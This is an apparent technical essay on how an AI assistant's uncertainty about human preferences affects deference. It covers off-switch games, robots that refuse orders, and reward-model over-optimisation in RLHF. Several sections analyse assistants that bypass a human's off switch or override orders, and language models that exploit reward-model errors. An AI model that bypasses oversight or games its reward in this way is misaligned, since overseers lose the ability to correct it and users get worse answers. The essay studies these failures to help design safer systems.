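- **Maximum likelihood (MLE)** is the θ that makes the person's behaviour most probable. It ignores the prior.
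- **Maximum a posteriori (MAP)** is the θ with the highest probability once the prior is included.
- **The posterior mean** is the average of θ over the whole belief.

Suppose an assistant books hotels, and θ is how much more a quiet room is worth to its user than an ordinary one. The assistant thinks θ is 0, 1 or 4. A hotel offers both rooms at the same price and she picks the quiet one. With β = 1, the assistant updates as follows:

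| θ | Prior | Chance that she picks the quiet room | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 49% |
| 1 | 30% | 73% | 36% |
| 4 | 10% | 98% | 16% |

The MLE is 4, the MAP estimate is 0 and the posterior mean is 0.99. If the next hotel adds a surcharge worth 0.5 for a quiet room, an assistant using the MLE or the mean will pay it and one using the MAP estimate won't. If the surcharge is worth 2, only the assistant using the MLE will pay it.

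Because the reward is linear in θ, an assistant that maximises expected reward and can learn nothing more loses nothing by using the mean. The other two estimates can lower its expected reward even then. At a surcharge of 2, the MLE assistant loses about 1 per booking on average.

The mean is not enough when the assistant can ask the user about θ. At a surcharge of 2, the assistant would book the ordinary room. If it asked first and the user answered correctly, there would be a 16% chance of learning that θ is 4 and gaining 2 by switching rooms, so the question is worth about 0.32. An assistant that treats the mean, 0.99, as the true value of θ gives the question no value because it expects the answer to leave the booking unchanged. For the same reason, it undervalues waiting to see what the user does or letting her veto the booking.

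### What dropping the belief saves

The posterior mean is a single number, but computing it exactly requires the whole posterior distribution. Milli and colleagues note that this can take a lot of computation in complex environments. The usual method draws many samples of θ from the posterior and works out how a person with each sampled θ would behave. MLE and MAP only require a search for the θ that maximizes the likelihood or the posterior, respectively. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* cites a 2011 method by Choi and Kim that replaced the sampling in Bayesian IRL with a MAP estimate to reduce computation.

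The Google Maps system uses a single reward for each stretch of road, so it can store the rewards in a database in advance and answer each request with a fast search. Even a Gaussian distribution over the 360 million parameters of its largest model would need a table of about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ variances and covariances. A navigation app can work without an estimate of its uncertainty because a driver who dislikes the route can take another, but an assistant that acts on its own has more need for one.

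### The off switch when the assistant is certain

In the off-switch game, the assistant's incentive to wait for the human's decision is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is what the action is worth to her and π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead. If the assistant is certain that U equals some number u, there is nothing left to average:

- if u is positive, Δ = π(u)u − u = −u(1 − π(u));
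- if u is negative, Δ = π(u)u = −|u|π(u).

With a single reward estimate, Δ, the assistant's expected gain from waiting for the human's decision, cannot be above zero. The assistant treats its estimate as correct, so it expects the human either to confirm the right decision or to get it wrong. If the estimated reward is u = 1 and the human's rationality is β = 1, she lets the action go ahead 73% of the time, so Δ ≈ 0.73 − 1 = −0.27 and the assistant bypasses her. At β = 5, the expected loss from waiting shrinks to 0.007, but the assistant still bypasses her. Δ reaches zero only if she never makes mistakes, and the assistant is then indifferent between waiting and bypassing her.

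Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but the formula printed in their proof appears to have the two cases swapped. As printed, it would give +0.73 in this example, so the assistant would gain by waiting for someone who can only make things worse. Their formula for Gaussian beliefs matches the version above. When the standard deviation is zero, it reduces to −|μ| times the probability of a correction, which is again −0.27.

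With the same human and a reward belief that had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the assistant's incentive to wait was 0.21. Replacing that belief with its mean lowered the incentive to −0.27. Although the mean is the best estimate for choosing an action, it is therefore a bad guide to whether the assistant should defer to someone else.

### A signalling game with learned preferences

The original game takes the robot's belief as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* adds a step in which the robot learns it. The human first sends a message of comparisons, for example that she prefers a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The robot fits a Gaussian process to these comparisons to estimate how much she would like any amount of butter and how uncertain that estimate is. It can then cook a new recipe in place of her usual one, do nothing, or leave the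 decision to her. Her comparisons and her final decision may both contain errors.

The paper proves when deferring is the robot's best choice:

| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never makes mistakes | No worse than the alternatives | Always best |
| Human makes mistakes | Never best | Best in some cases, depending on her errors and the robot's uncertainty |

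If messages carry a penalty, the top-left case changes too. A robot that is certain of the reward then never defers, even to a perfect human, because it would incur the penalty for an answer it thinks it already has. The proofs depend only on whether the robot's belief has any spread, so a robot that is certain behaves the same way whether it is right or wrong.

The paper also reports a simulation of 1,000 humans with random tastes, each of whom sent 30 noisy comparisons. One of four robots used a MAP estimate, which the paper treats as equivalent to a neural network that outputs a single utility. The other three kept a full belief or one of two Gaussian approximations to it. The MAP robot never deferred. The others sometimes did, and their decisions differed little. The paper concludes that designers shouldn't build such robots on models that provide no measure of uncertainty.

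The theorem guarantees the MAP robot's result. We learn more from the robot that needed the least computation among the other three. It used the Laplace approximation, which centres a Gaussian on the same MAP estimate, so the two robots had the same best guess and only the spread around it made one of them defer. A rough measure of uncertainty may therefore be enough to make a robot defer. But these robots knew the distribution that the humans' tastes came from, which the paper notes is unlikely in practice. The paper also counts every decision not to defer as disabling the off switch, although a robot that starts cooking without asking might still stop when told to.

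### Why the crudest estimate can be the most obedient

Milli and colleagues found an advantage of point estimates that seems to contradict the points above. Their robot, which can refuse orders, earns the most reward by using the posterior mean if its model is right. But they prove that the MLE robot would follow a person's first order whenever some other robot that acts on an estimate of θ would, provided the MLE robot's limit on the size of θ is high enough. Robots that use the MAP estimate or the posterior mean can refuse orders that the MLE robot would carry out.

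Suppose the hotel assistant has its original prior, and the user's first order is for a quiet room with a surcharge worth 2. The MLE of quiet's value to her is 4, so an assistant that uses the MLE books the room. The prior favours low values, so the posterior mean is 1.80, which is less than the surcharge. An assistant that uses the posterior mean therefore concludes that she has probably made a mistake and books the ordinary room.

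Suppose the assistant assumes β = 2 instead of 1. The MLE is still 4, but the posterior mean rises to 2.96 because the order now counts as stronger evidence. An assistant using the posterior mean refused her before and now obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong β never changes what the MLE robot does but can change what the optimal robot does. Changing β only rescales the MLE robot's weights, but it changes how heavily the optimal robot weighs the order against its prior.

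The proof requires the robot to be free to rescale θ, which may not be possible with a short list of goals. Suppose a user picks tea over coffee 80% of the time and the difference in value can only be 1 or 3. The MLE of the difference is 1 if the robot assumes β = 1 and 3 if it assumes β = 0.5.

The apparent contradiction with the off-switch game comes from timing. Milli and colleagues' robot has already received the order, so its response depends on how far the order moves its estimate, and the MLE robot has no prior to limit that change. The off-switch assistant must choose whether to wait for the person's decision before she makes it. A designer could therefore build an assistant that follows the first order it hears but has no incentive to give the person time to issue one.

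The MLE robot also becomes less obedient over time, because each new order is a smaller share of the evidence and moves the estimate less. In simulation, the robot followed fewer orders as it learned, until it followed only those that were best for the person. This is an improvement for someone who makes mistakes, as long as the robot has learned the right reward.

### A full belief narrows too

Keeping the full distribution only delays this problem. Suppose an assistant's belief about an action's value is Gaussian with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 2. If each piece of evidence is as informative as the prior and the mean stays at 1, the variance σ² falls to 4/(n + 1) after n pieces. The assistant defers to a Boltzmann-rational human only if her rationality parameter β is above 2|μ|/σ², which here is (n + 1)/2. If her β is 2, the assistant defers to her at first, is indifferent after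 three pieces of evidence, and acts alone after four. After 99 pieces, it would defer only to someone with a β above 50.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the problem of fully updated deference as a dispute between two AI safety organisations, MIRI (where Eliezer Yudkowsky works) and CHAI (Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed assistance games). In the post's example, an AI that sets out to serve human preferences decides to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask people about colours, but no reason to stop making paperclips when they tell it to.

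Critics of the approach argue that an uncertain AI would do better to learn by observing people than to let them shut it down. If so, the designer still needs a prior and a human model that lead the AI to the right answer after it has seen the evidence. Many of these critics became interested in machines that accept correction because they doubt that anyone can supply such a prior and model.

The critics are right that uncertainty can't guarantee correction in the long run. The usual defence is that an assistant with a correct model stops deferring only once it knows better than the person, but the delivery robot in the park became very confident in a false reward. Uncertainty still matters early on, when the assistant has seen little and is most likely to be wrong. An assistant with a point estimate skips that period and behaves from its first day as one with a distribution would after years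 of evidence.

### Language-model rewards and over-optimisation

Reward models for language models are maximum-likelihood point estimates on a very large scale. They usually output one score per answer, with no indication of how reliable it is. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring this reliability, says that most approaches still work this way.

A single score causes trouble when developers optimise hard against it. Suppose a language model's answers are worth between 0 and 3 to users, spread evenly, and the reward model scores them correctly. One answer in 1,000 contains a trick that is worth −5 to users, but the reward model gives it 10. The developer generates N answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling:

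| N | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | −2.1 |

The reward model is equally accurate in both rows, but a longer search is more likely to find the trick. This is called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking, and reinforcement learning causes it too. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern that Leo Gao and colleagues established in 2023. As training goes on, the reward model's score diverges from that of a stronger "gold" model that stands in for human judgement. Typical results are flattery and needlessly long answers.

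Developers usually limit the damage with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty's coefficient, here τ, controls how far training can move the model. But the penalty applies to every unusual answer, whether or not the reward model scores it reliably.

### Penalising what the reward model doesn't know

A more targeted remedy lowers the score of answers whose reward estimates are uncertain. The most common way to measure this uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random starting points and see how much their scores disagree. Three popular ways to combine the scores are taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), taking the lowest score prevents over-optimisation as long as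 at least one model in the ensemble doesn't overestimate the true reward.

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules approximate or are limits of one formula:

r̃ = −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)]

The expectation is over the possible rewards r for an answer. The formula describes an imaginary opponent who can shift probability towards low rewards but faces a penalty that grows the further they shift it. When τ is very large, the penalty prevents any shift and r̃ is the average reward, while as τ approaches zero, r̃ becomes the lowest reward. If the rewards are Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², r̃ is exactly μ − σ²/(2τ), so the formula also gives the size of the variance penalty, which developers otherwise set by trial and error.

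If eight of ten reward models score an answer at 3, and the other two detect a problem and score it at −1, the average score is 2.2.

| τ | Full formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | −0.52 | −2.54 |

In the last row, the variance penalty gives a score lower than all ten models' scores, which no beliefs based on those scores could justify. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default, because the full formula is sensitive to outliers and small ensembles give little information about the shape of the distribution. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71% for five models. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show that the recommended penalty works better in training.

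Ensembles also fail when their members make the same mistake. If every member has learned to favor longer answers, all will give a padded answer a high score, and their agreement will look like confidence. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and objects to the computation needed to run several reward models.

Some methods use less compute by estimating uncertainty from one model. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a reward model that outputs a distribution for each answer, and subtracts a penalty during training to keep the language model to answers the reward model can score reliably. RewardUQ compared four methods, two of them ensembles, on reward models with up to 32 billion parameters. A Bayesian version of the final layer did best in most settings but lost to an ensemble on one of the three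 training datasets. The choice of starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The gains from increasing model size diminished as models grew, which the researchers attribute to larger models being more overconfident. They deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so a method that ranks highly in their tests might not prevent over-optimisation.

Duan, Rong and colleagues did train language models with theirs. Their *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds each score from a small number of non-negative factors, and treats both the factors in an answer and their weights as uncertain. With 40,000 training examples and a small base model, it compared with two standard alternatives as follows:

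| Reward model | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 65.2% |
| Bayesian, non-negative | 74.2% | 72.5% |

On a test in which the worse answers were deliberately longer, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 with the single-score model to 0.123. Duan and colleagues then used a larger version to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers 50% of the time and the original's 22%, with the rest tied. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and, on average, preferred the trained model in 51% of cases and the original in 31%.

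These gains are useful, but it is unclear how much of them comes from representing uncertainty. The model also forces most factors to be inactive, which by itself discourages reliance on things like length. The human comparison was with the untrained model, not one trained on an ordinary reward model.

### Sending uncertain cases to a judge

Uncertainty can also tell a system when to get a second opinion. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, let a fast reward model compare most pairs of answers and sent the pairs it was unsure about to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and more accurate language model. They compared this with sending the same number of pairs at random:

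| Test | No judge | Random pairs | Uncertain pairs | Judge sees every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 42.5% of pairs sent | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench, 44.1% of pairs sent | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, the system got most of the judge's benefit in a little over half the time. The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a language model. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 28.1% with no judge. When the judge saw about 18% of pairs, the win rate was 28.5% if those pairs were chosen at random and 29.8% if they were chosen for uncertainty.

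This is closer to deference than a penalty is, because the system flags cases it might get wrong and leaves the decision to a second system, though that system also makes errors. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes related cascades, in which a cheap judge forwards the cases where its confidence is low, and reports that the routing in one cascade worked less well on pairs designed to mislead by style. It also cites a 2026 finding that how badly a model hacks a language-model judge depends on the judge's accuracy.

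### What the uncertainty is about

These systems distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from variation in people's choices and remains however much data is collected. RewardUQ measures epistemic uncertainty. Xu and colleagues estimate both, but use only epistemic uncertainty to decide which pairs to send to a judge, because a judge can't resolve real disagreement between people.

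Epistemic uncertainty about a reward model is similar to the belief in an assistance game, since both concern a reward function that the evidence doesn't fully determine. But the reward model fits one function to all users, while the belief is about the reward of the particular user being helped. Suppose half of all users want summaries as bullet points and half want paragraphs, and each gets a reward of 1 for their preferred format and 0 for the other. A reward model trained on a million comparisons would have almost no epistemic uncertainty, and it would score the two formats equally, as it would if no user had a preference. An assistant trained on those scores would pick either format and satisfy half its users. An assistant that asked each user first would satisfy all of them, which would raise the average reward by 0.5.

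The reward model has plenty of data about people in general but none about this user. Its aleatoric uncertainty is some indication that asking might help, but it reflects both differences between people and careless answers, and asking about format wouldn't fix the careless answers. Xu and colleagues are right that a judge can't resolve such cases, but the user could resolve them in a few words.

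Even disagreement within an ensemble of reward models may not reflect uncertainty about what people want. Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change how the answers compare, so two reward models can give very different scores while agreeing on every choice, as Xu and colleagues point out. They avoid this problem by measuring uncertainty about which of two answers is better. RewardUQ keeps the average score near zero during training for the same reason.

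These systems use uncertainty to lower scores, discard training examples, choose which comparisons to pay annotators for, or call a stronger model. None uses it to decide when to defer to the user. All of these uses affect the language model during training. The trained model doesn't normally use the reward model during a conversation, so it has no access to the uncertainty when it could ask the user. Xu and colleagues suggest, as future work, sending the most uncertain cases to human annotators, but those annotators would not be the user.

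A penalty can't replace a belief here, because it combines the estimated value and its uncertainty into one score. Suppose one action is certainly worth 1 and another has a Gaussian value with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. With τ = 1, both have a penalised score of 1. Letting a perfectly rational person check the first action gains nothing, but letting her check the second gains about 0.06. An assistant that has only the scores can't tell which action to check. If clarifying questions are rare in the preference data, the penalty could also discourage the assistant from asking them.

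The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) gives a hypothetical example of deference. A model that manages a computer network is uncertain whether the operator would approve a route change, so it explains the trade-off and asks for confirmation. The book lists this among directions for future research.
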